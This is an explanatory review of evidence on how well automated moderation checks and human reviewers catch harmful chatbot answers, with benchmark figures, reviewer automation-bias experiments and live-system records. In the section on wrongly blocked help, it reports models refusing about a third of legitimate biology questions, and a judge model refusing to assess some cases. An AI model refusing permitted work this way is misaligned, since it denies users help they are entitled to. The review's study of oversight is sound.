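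The general models had some advantages, however. Le Jeune and colleagues wrote the policy's categories after studying these same incidents, and GPT-4o drafted the corrected answers, which people then edited, before judging them. The ordinary classifiers scored low partly because the test included categories they weren't built to detect, such as damage to a company's brand. Misinformation, the most common category, accounted for more than a third of the incidents, and a filter for hate and violence isn't designed to flag a politely worded falsehood.

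The scoring also favored many of the moderation systems. In the failures, a flag on the user's message counted as a detection even if the system passed the chatbot's bad answer. In the corrected versions, the researchers scored only the chatbot's messages. A system that flagged an alarming question could therefore get credit for detecting the failure, without getting a false alarm for flagging the same question in the corrected version.

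The 68 failures are not typical of what goes wrong either. They all became public, and an answer blocked by a company's filter would usually have left nothing to report. The researchers also selected cases that harmed the deploying organisation, mostly its reputation. A chatbot that swears at a customer is more likely to make the news than one that gives a parent the wrong income limit. The researchers work at Giskard, which sells AI testing and would benefit if companies concluded that filters are not enough.

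The sample is also small, as the paper acknowledges. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's detection rate is roughly 80% to 95%, and a check with no false alarms in 68 conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 4%. All three general models are now old. These problems still seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 8 failures caught and 61. An organisation that installed OpenAI's filter and assumed it covered every failure would have been wrong about most of these incidents.

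### Newer checks on well-defined harms

Newer classifiers do better on the harms they are built for. *RealGuard* (2026) compares checks on five public sets of harmful and harmless answers, using F1, the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision, where 100 means no errors. Llama Guard 4 averaged 64.4 and the best version of Qwen3Guard averaged 81.3. But a classifier's score can vary widely between sets. The older Llama Guard 3 scored 90.4 on one set and 44.9 on another.

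In medicine, the number of unsafe answers a check has to catch depends heavily on the model. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 high-risk medical questions to 15 language models and also tested four added checks. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the questions and GPT-5.5 to 4.1%, as judged by another model. A small Llama model gave unsafe answers to 1.6%, but a version adapted for medicine did so for 61.2%. The added checks prevented some failures, but often with a loss of safe and useful advice.

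A check designed for one narrow task can do very well, at least on its developer's own data. In a set of 1,800 messages, Verily's filter for mental-health crises detected 99.0% of the crisis messages, missing 9, and wrongly flagged 7 other messages, according to *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025).

*InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four general models in conversations with people caring for relatives. On average, the models recognised 36.9% of explicit statements, such as a caregiver saying they wanted to die, but only 13.8% of indirect signals. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognised 58.3% of the explicit statements and 31.2% of the indirect signals. These results are provisional because another model did the scoring, and they cover chatbots' own responses, not dedicated filters like Verily's. But they suggest that a high score on explicit messages may not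 carry over to indirect ones.

### An organisation's own rules

A bank or a law firm needs checks for violations that a general filter was not designed to catch. In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took rules from more than 150 policy documents and had language models write examples that broke them. Azure's filter caught none of the finance violations and 0.3% of the legal ones, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 86.0% and 74.3%. The examples are synthetic and some of the researchers work for Virtue AI, a security company, but the test data alone are unlikely to explain a rate of zero, and the filter evidently did not cover those rules.

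Policy-reading checks are meant to solve this problem. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 model-written conversations of about 13 turns each. The checks had to name every rule that a conversation broke. At the easiest level, each policy had about 16 independent rules. The middle level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrote the policy around invented concepts so that a model couldn't rely on what it had already learned about safety.

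| Check | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The table gives the share of conversations in which the check named exactly the right set of rules, not the detection rate. The average conversation broke about six rules, and a check that named five of them would fail the test but still block the conversation. An organisation that only needs to decide whether to block an answer can therefore expect better results than those in the table, but one that uses the named rule to decide who should review the case has more reason to worry.

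Some of the errors would matter either way. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it had endorsed. It also refused to assess 7.9% of the cases, which Zhang and colleagues left out of the scores. An organisation would have to decide how to handle answers that its check refuses to assess. When the smaller model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, judged one rule at a time, its score at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, but this required many more calls per conversation.

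Developers of newer checks report higher figures on their own tests. The 8B version of *AdaGuard* (2026) reached 88.4% accuracy with policies of 51 to 100 rules and named the exact set of broken rules in 77.2% of cases. The two benchmarks differ too much to tell how much of the improvement comes from the check. Policies that forbid something usually allowed remain difficult. In *SingGuard* (2026), a purpose-built check judged 57% of such cases correctly, compared with 38% for a general model of 8 billion parameters. When Roblox tested existing checks against its own detailed policy, most performed poorly and some had an F1 below 30, according to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025).

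### Other languages

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested automated checks in English and ten African languages. Starting from questions by experts such as health workers and lawyers, they used language models to write policies and conversations, which they translated with Google Translate. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had an F1 of 97.3 when the policy and conversation were both in English, and 78.3 when both were in an African language. For the larger 120B version, F1 fell from 95.1 to 52.0.

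Scores fell less when the policy stayed in English, to 84.9 and 81.5. Some of the drop may come from bad translation. The researchers discarded the worst translations, but native speakers reviewed samples in only four languages. A user of one of these languages would still be unwise to rely on an English test result.

The gap may be smaller elsewhere. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested models' safeguards in several languages and found that they tended to be only slightly weaker in languages other than English, depending on the type of harm.

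### Wrong facts

Wrong answers like the one about childcare need a different kind of check. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes two approaches. One treats disagreement between repeated answers to the same question as a warning, so it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. The other compares the answer with documents the system has retrieved. It could have caught the childcare error only if the system had retrieved the page with the £100,000 limit.

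There is little evidence on how well either approach works in live services. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes a demonstration with 35 participants in which Mozilla.ai gave model judges access to web search. The judges reached the same verdict with and without search 90% of the time. In one case, search exposed an error that the judge without search had missed, and the verdict changed from a pass to borderline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on every run, while GPT-5 Nano hardly ever did, so giving a check access to sources doesn't ensure that it will use them. The demonstration also didn't measure a detection rate, so it can't show how many factual errors the judges missed.

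### The cost of wrongly blocked help

Checks that catch more harm often block more harmless requests too. *PGuard* (2026) tested several versions of its check on real harmless traffic, and they blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of questions and 2.3% to 2.8% of answers. At a million harmless questions a day, a rate of 3.7% would block about 37,000 of them. On two test sets designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, the versions blocked 6.1% to 15.4% of questions.

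General-purpose models don't always do as well as they did in the test by Le Jeune and colleagues. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), those used as moderators had an average false alarm rate of 32.9%. Some had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, which may explain part of the difference. Four dedicated checks had fewer false alarms but could miss more harm outside the categories they were built for.

The model itself may also refuse before any added check runs. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of legitimate biology questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. An organisation deploying either Claude model couldn't reduce refusals of such questions to 20% by loosening its own check.

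These refusals can also make an added check look more useful than it is. Mahato measured how much more often a system intervened on risky questions than on similar harmless ones. Opus alone had a gap of 55.3 percentage points. One added check reduced the gap by 4.3 points, and another left it unchanged. Both combinations still passed the study's test for distinguishing risky questions from harmless ones. Someone who saw only the combined results might have attributed the gap to the added checks, although neither had widened it.

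Blocking can do the most damage when people have a good reason to deal with a harmful subject. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used Gemini to rate content that TikTok showed to users. Google's safety layer blocked only about 1.1% of the inputs overall, but it blocked about 4.8% of those from searches for nudity and almost none from searches for gambling. The study therefore underestimated how common some of the harmful material was. In medicine, Li and colleagues argue that a generic refusal isn't enough when the user needs safe advice or directions to care. Someone who asks about an overdose that has already happened needs to know how to get emergency help.

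### From a test set to live traffic

A test score depends partly on how the test was labelled. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a miss rate of 9.5% on an English benchmark, which fell to 3.1% after the developers corrected the labels. If the corrections are right, about two thirds of the apparent misses were errors in the benchmark. But the developers were correcting a test of their own product, so an independent review of the labels would be useful.

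The score also depends on a threshold that may not suit ordinary users. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a check that flagged all 120 ordinary conversations in one sample when its threshold came from one benchmark, and none of about 1,000 when its threshold came from another. A different check flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of the larger sample, depending on which version of the second benchmark was used to set the threshold.

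Real users also say things that test writers don't anticipate. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Ash got nearly perfect scores on two published safety tests. Among 20,000 real sessions, however, clinicians confirmed 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that its separate safety classifier had missed. The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the classifier missed later messages written only in that code. The published tests examined the chatbot's replies, so they couldn't have revealed what the classifier missed.

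A good benchmark score is evidence that a check can recognise harm like the examples in the test, in the same language and at the same threshold. A very bad score on the harm an organisation cares about is often more informative, because it gives a good reason not to rely on the check. Neither score shows what share of the flags sent to reviewers will be correct or how many harmful answers will reach users. The organisation can estimate these only from labelled samples of its own conversations.

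## Experiments on people who review AI output

Reviewers in the invented service were assumed to recognise 70% of the harmful answers in their queue. In the published experiment closest to that job, physicians recognised about a third.

### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

Joshua Biro and colleagues ran the experiment in the Baltimore-Washington area and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages like those patients send through a clinic's website, each with a reply drafted by AI. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it to the fictitious patient.

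Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes serious faults in four of the drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug, although they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal complication of diabetes.

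For each fault, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Between seven and nine (35% to 45%) sent the faulty draft unedited. At least four physicians per draft therefore changed something else and left the fault in place, so an organisation that treated edits as proof of careful reading would have been misled.

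PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Afterwards, 75% of the physicians judged the drafts safe to use and 90% said they trusted them.

If the reviewers in the invented service did equally badly, they would block 300 of the 900 harmful answers that the automated check flags each day. The other 600, plus the 100 that the check missed, would reach users, for a total of 700 compared with 370 under the original assumption. This comparison is rough because the physicians read unflagged drafts, and a flag might have made them look harder.

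The study is also small. Five of the 20 physicians caught the missed ketoacidosis, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 50%. Physicians might take more care with their own patients, or less at the end of a long day. All 20 worked from AI drafts, so it is unknown how many would have recognised ketoacidosis if they had read the parent's message and written their own reply.

### An obvious error under two labels

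A reviewer may miss an error because it is hard to see. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed most of that difficulty by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of its five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 in one version, which had four correct answers, and 2 in the other, which had one. Each teacher saw one version and then gave their own mark. The researchers also randomly varied whether the 5 was attributed to a colleague or to an AI grader.

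The researchers measured how far this mark was from the fair one. A teacher who accepted the 5 would be 3 points off. When the mark under review was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.59 if they thought an AI had. After the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and teaching experience, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average gap under the human label, compared with 14% before adjustment. When the mark under review was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

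The errors that teachers left under both labels seem more worrying than the difference between the labels. Even with a list of the correct answers, teachers who thought they were checking a colleague's mark left almost half of the original error when the mark was too harsh and nearly two thirds when it was too generous. The AI label added only about a tenth of the original error, and only when the mark was too harsh.

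Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they thought the AI was competent. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and because they report in one place that the AI label raised perceived ability and in another that teachers rated human graders higher. The label effect was significant only among teachers who were confident with technology. The confidence intervals for some subgroups overlap, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the most tech-savvy staff make the best reviewers.

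No real student's grade depended on the outcome, and each teacher marked one exercise. In a real classroom, teachers would not have a list of which answers were correct, so errors would be harder to find.

### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted the chatbot, and the physicians exposed to the errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course didn't fully protect them, and the trial couldn't test whether it helped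 because everyone had taken it.

In that trial, the researchers planted the errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) instead used mistakes that an AI system made by itself. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, 46 physicians working in dermatology gave an answer, saw the system's answer with its cited sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

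This is a good result for a doctor who wants advice. An auditing layer has a different purpose, which is to make the AI's answers safer than they would be without a reviewer. The paper's counts can be rearranged to test that:

| AI's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Total | 736 | 608 | 128 |

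The AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians' final answers were less accurate than the AI answers they were checking. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, again about a third, and a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right.

These were quiz questions from public test sets, which the AI may have seen in training. Accuracy also counts every error equally, so a reviewer who introduces a few harmless errors but stops a dangerous prescription may still be worth having. Still, other trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which physicians working with a language model did not automatically do better than the model alone, although in two of them they did better than physicians without it.

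Some experiments find much less harm from wrong advice. In a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong AI output misled pathologists in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. That figure is low mostly because the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. If all 12 came from those 120, as seems likely, the pathologists were misled in 10% of the cases where the AI was wrong, which is still a good result.

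### Why reviewers let errors through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it independently. Psychologists use the term complacency when people watch a system less closely because it usually works. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed both to how people divide their attention. For example, a physician with 50 messages to answer has good reason to spend less time on the ones that look finished.

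The effect also appears in tasks that people find easy. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells. Those who had help from a biased AI made errors on the one type of pattern where its advice was wrong and almost none on the others, so task difficulty can't explain their mistakes.

Anchoring means starting from a suggested answer and adjusting it too little. It probably explains much of why the teachers moved away from the 5 but stopped short of the fair mark. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) looked for both effects in pathologists' estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the pathologists switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. These switches corrected 29 errors and introduced 38 new ones.

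In the same study, the experts abandoned correct judgments in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but when they did so under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. The numbers are small and the analysis is only descriptive, so it doesn't rule out an effect of pressure on how often experts abandon correct judgments.

A draft also draws the reviewer's attention to what it contains. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn medical conversations into notes, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Two of the four faults in the patient-message experiment were omissions. The draft about the child could have read as good advice on a stomach bug.

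When errors are rare, reviewers get little practice at finding them and see plenty of evidence that the system works. Biro and colleagues suspected that this had made the physicians in their study less vigilant, even though four of the 18 drafts were faulty, a far higher rate than most organisations would tolerate in a live service.

Sometimes the reviewer doesn't know enough to catch an error. A physician who hasn't followed changes in vaccination guidance can't tell that a draft is out of date, however carefully they read it. An official who didn't know about the £100,000 limit for tax-free childcare would have approved the answer that Dan Neidle received.

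### Ability and readiness to object

These causes call for different remedies, but a detection rate alone can't distinguish them. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes between how well reviewers can tell faulty drafts from sound ones and how readily they object.

The theory assumes that each draft arouses some amount of suspicion. Faulty drafts arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer objects when suspicion passes a threshold. The reviewer's ability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The position of the threshold is written c. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to object, and a negative c means that they object readily. If z converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve, then:

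d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Suppose three reviewers each read 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty drafts caught (of 100) | Sound drafts wrongly stopped (of 900) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| B | 90 | 270 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 2.56 | 0.00 |

B catches more faulty drafts than A only because B objects more often, and B also stops three times as many sound drafts. C is better than both at telling faulty drafts from sound ones. A manager who looked only at the faulty drafts would rate B and C equally.

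The theory also shows why rare errors are a problem even for a reviewer who never gets tired. Imagine that someone with A's ability wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and considers a missed fault no worse than a needless objection. If p is the share of drafts that are faulty, the best threshold is:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

With 10% of drafts faulty, this reviewer should catch only about 38% of them. With 1% faulty, it falls to 5%, because almost every suspicious-looking draft is a sound one. The reviewer's ability hasn't changed at all. (In the invented service, about 1.8% of the flagged answers are harmful.)

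If the organisation instead tells the reviewer that a missed fault is 99 times as bad as a needless objection, the best threshold at a 1% fault rate moves to zero. The reviewer then catches 82% of the faulty drafts but also stops 18% of the sound ones. In 1,000 drafts, the reviewer makes about 180 needless objections to catch eight faults. An organisation that wants a high detection rate has to accept many needless objections or find reviewers who are better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones.

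People don't calculate thresholds like this, but the distinction helps to interpret the experiments. Goulas and colleagues gave the teachers the information needed to work out the fair mark, so the AI label probably affected their readiness to change it more than their ability to see the error. To make the same distinction for the physicians, one would need to know how often they changed sound drafts without good reason. Where a reviewer lacks the relevant knowledge, faulty and sound drafts look the same and d′ is zero. Telling that reviewer to object more often would stop the same proportion of sound drafts as faulty ones.

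### What makes review work better

Human review can remove most errors under the right conditions. *For the record* cites a study of medical notes produced by speech recognition, in which review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers of such notes can compare the text with a recording or with their own memory of the conversation. Someone checking a chatbot's answer about tax has to look up the rule to make a similar check.

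An obvious way to give reviewers evidence is to show it beside the draft. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the citations carried useful information. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians judged that a source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 76.9% of cases with an apparently supporting source and 34% of cases without one.

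But wrong answers were also more persuasive when a source seemed to support them. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The researchers didn't randomly assign the supporting sources, and physicians already persuaded by an answer may have read its sources more generously. Still, an organisation shouldn't assume that links will help reviewers resist errors. Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

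Another common suggestion is that reviewers should make their own judgment before they see the AI's, so that they can't anchor on it, though this means doing the work twice. Everyone in the study by Chanda and colleagues judged first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether they would have given up more in that order. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, included both orders. Physicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may matter less than the suggestion implies.

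In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned later said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't. The paper concludes that warnings reduce how much people adopt an AI's bias. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day.

The effect of a more specific warning might last longer. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomised trial that gives physicians the model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Colours that track the model's real errors could help reviewers see which cases to check closely, but a reassuring colour on a wrong answer could do the same damage as a citation that seems to support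 it.

Sending reviewers fewer and better-chosen cases has been proposed more than tested. The arithmetic above supports it, because reviewers should object more readily when more of the drafts are faulty. But the cases left out of the queue would get no human review, so the benefit depends on how well the automated check selects cases. An organisation could test whether its own reviewers improve by planting known faulty drafts in the queue.

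Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a draft, because recognising a fault doesn't help the end user if the answer goes out anyway. None of these experiments compared reviewers who had that authority with reviewers who didn't. The physicians could rewrite any draft and the teachers could give any mark, yet both groups still let errors stand. Authority therefore seems necessary but far from sufficient, so a law requiring that a human be able to intervene probably won't ensure that errors are corrected.

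### The cost of editing

People usually draft replies with AI to save time, but reviewing the drafts carefully takes time too. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much work drafts would save at Dartmouth Health, a rural American health system. They used most of a set of 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians to train models, and tested drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages each.

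For each message, an automated judge compared the AI's draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and counted what the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into the reply. By this measure, the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26% compared with starting from scratch.

A colleague's reply would have reduced the estimated editing by only 24%. Clinicians evidently write quite different replies to the same message. Much of that editing therefore has nothing to do with errors, and better models may not improve the score much. Clinicians might also be content to send a draft that differs from what they would have written, and the patient-message experiment suggests that they often are, including when they shouldn't be.

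More worryingly, models without special instructions or training asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require some changes in diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant. To fix a draft like that, a reviewer has to think through the patient's message from scratch, which is most of the work of writing a reply.

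Dartmouth says that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would spend writing, but the study didn't time anyone. Tim Burdick, a physician and one of its researchers, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts help substantially only when the physician has to edit less than 30% of the content.

Clinics that use such drafts have measured modest gains. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that NYU researchers found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing might offset. At a large New York health system, 75 professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts available, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The AI produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received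 a reply, so staff had more to review. Longer documents take more time. In one simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, nine times the 30 seconds allowed for each flagged answer in the invented service.

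## Records from systems in use

An organisation running a live system has no list of the errors its reviewers should find, unlike the researchers who put four faulty drafts among eighteen for physicians to review. It has logs, counts of flags and notes of what its staff decided, and it often chooses which of these to publish.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of three problems in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied those shares by 800 million weekly users to get numbers of people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) did the same for suicidal planning with a newer count of 900 million. The last column extends NPR's calculation to the other two rows.

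| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The rows can't be added together, because some people show more than one sign. The last column assumes that the shares haven't changed since 2025. More recent figures from OpenAI measure how its models respond and don't update the number of people in distress. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

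To get the 2025 estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and looked for matching conversations in real traffic. It concedes that a system that finds a useful share of these conversations will also flag some harmless ones. When a problem is this rare, those errors can swamp the estimate:

measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

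If 0.05% of users express suicidal plans, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.145% of users. That is close to the published 0.15%, but the true number among 800 million users would be 400,000 rather than 1.2 million. If the system instead raised no false alarms but caught only half of the cases, a measured 0.15% would mean 2.4 million people. OpenAI doesn't give its detection or false-alarm rate or say whether it corrected for them, though it does warn that the estimates may change materially. The true number is probably somewhere between hundreds of thousands and a few million.

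These figures also count people in distress rather than harmful answers. OpenAI estimates that after a model update, replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65% less often. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell how many bad replies remain. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but if 1.2 million people each received one relevant reply a week, the first would leave 42,000 bad replies a week and the second 4,200.

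OpenAI reports that 91% of its new model's replies met its standards in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It chose conversations on which models tend to fail, so the other 9% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary traffic. The standards are also debatable in some cases. Clinicians who graded replies to sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

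OpenAI wrote the definitions, ran the search and did the calculation, and outsiders can't repeat the work without the conversations. OpenAI also has an interest in looking safe. That is a better reason to doubt the improvement figures than the prevalence figures, because a company trying to look good would be unlikely to report that a million of its users a week may be planning suicide.

### How many flags, and how many are right

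There are better public records on school monitoring software than on most chatbots, because American school districts have to answer requests for documents. Thousands of districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices, flag possible signs of self-harm or violence, and alert officials. The arrangement is the same as an auditing layer's, except that the software checks children's writing instead of a model's answers.

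*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. Precision was therefore a little over a third, far higher than the 1.8% in the invented service.

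That figure depends on what officials were willing to call an issue, and the district had chosen the software and was defending it. An issue could be anything from a crude joke to a suicide note. Some false alarms were hard for students to contest. Officials called students from a photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity after the system had deleted the pictures from their school accounts. Students who had kept copies on their own devices could show that the pictures were harmless. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

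Staff struggled with the workload from the start. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reports that the superintendent said staff were unprepared and overwhelmed because they had not had enough training.

The Lawrence figures contain no detection rate. Lurye found that the companies keep even the rate of false alerts private, so outsiders can learn it only where a district tracks alerts itself.

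Counts from different districts are hard to compare. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, from an investigation by The Seattle Times and The Associated Press, covers Vancouver, Washington, where nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year. Alerts involved about one in four students at the district's arts school, including a girl who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. Lurye reports nearly 500 alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students. Taken at face value, Vancouver's annual rate is about 80 times higher.

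One figure counts students with any alert, and the other counts alerts that reached the school safety programme, which may have seen only the serious ones. The 80-fold difference therefore surely doesn't mean that Vancouver's pupils are 80 times more troubled. The number of flags depends on the settings and on where someone counts them, so a rise or fall is weak evidence about danger.

The records can also expose the people they are meant to protect. According to *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, by The Seattle Times and The Associated Press, reporters inadvertently got access to almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents through a records request in Vancouver. The documents had no password, so anyone with the link could have read them.

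Companies that moderate AI systems sometimes publish test results drawn from their own traffic, but these results don't show what share of live flags are correct. In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested versions of a moderation system that their company, Qiyuan Tech, runs on about 12 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day. The most accurate of the main versions wrongly flagged 7.1% of the harmless examples. The test had 1,500 examples, of which 934 were risky. If the system had caught all the risky ones, about 96% of its flags would have been correct. If only 1% of live messages were risky, that share would fall to about 12% at the same false alarm rate. Sun and Zhang warn that the test mix doesn't match live traffic.

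Someone has to create test cases from outside to find alerts that should have gone out but didn't. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's media, did this with more than a dozen test accounts on the teenage version of ChatGPT, which is supposed to alert parents to signs of serious risk. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that alerts about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often arrived late or not at all. OpenAI replied that parent and teen accounts can take hours to link, and that much of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. Common Sense Media said that some of its accounts had been linked long enough, and that none of them produced a timely alert.

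A dozen or so accounts are too few to establish a rate. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing when each pair of accounts became active. But even if OpenAI's explanation is correct, a parent who switches on the alerts in the evening may have no protection that night.

### Counting what the system blocked

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the American reporting system for child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires OpenAI to publish periodic reports on its moderation, including its use of automated tools and human moderators. Figures like these can show that a company is moderating and reporting content, and some of the CyberTipline reports may have helped to protect a child, but the figures can't show how much harm the company prevented.

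The number of harmful answers a check blocks does not show how many reached users. A check that blocks 900 in a day may have let through 100 or 2,100, depending on whether the system produced 1,000 or 3,000. The count rises if the service gains users, an administrator makes the check stricter, or one person rewords the same request ten times. It falls if people learn not to ask, but also if the check stops working, and the count alone does not show which happened.

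Nor does each blocked answer prevent one harm. Some users would have ignored the answer, and others will find the same information elsewhere.

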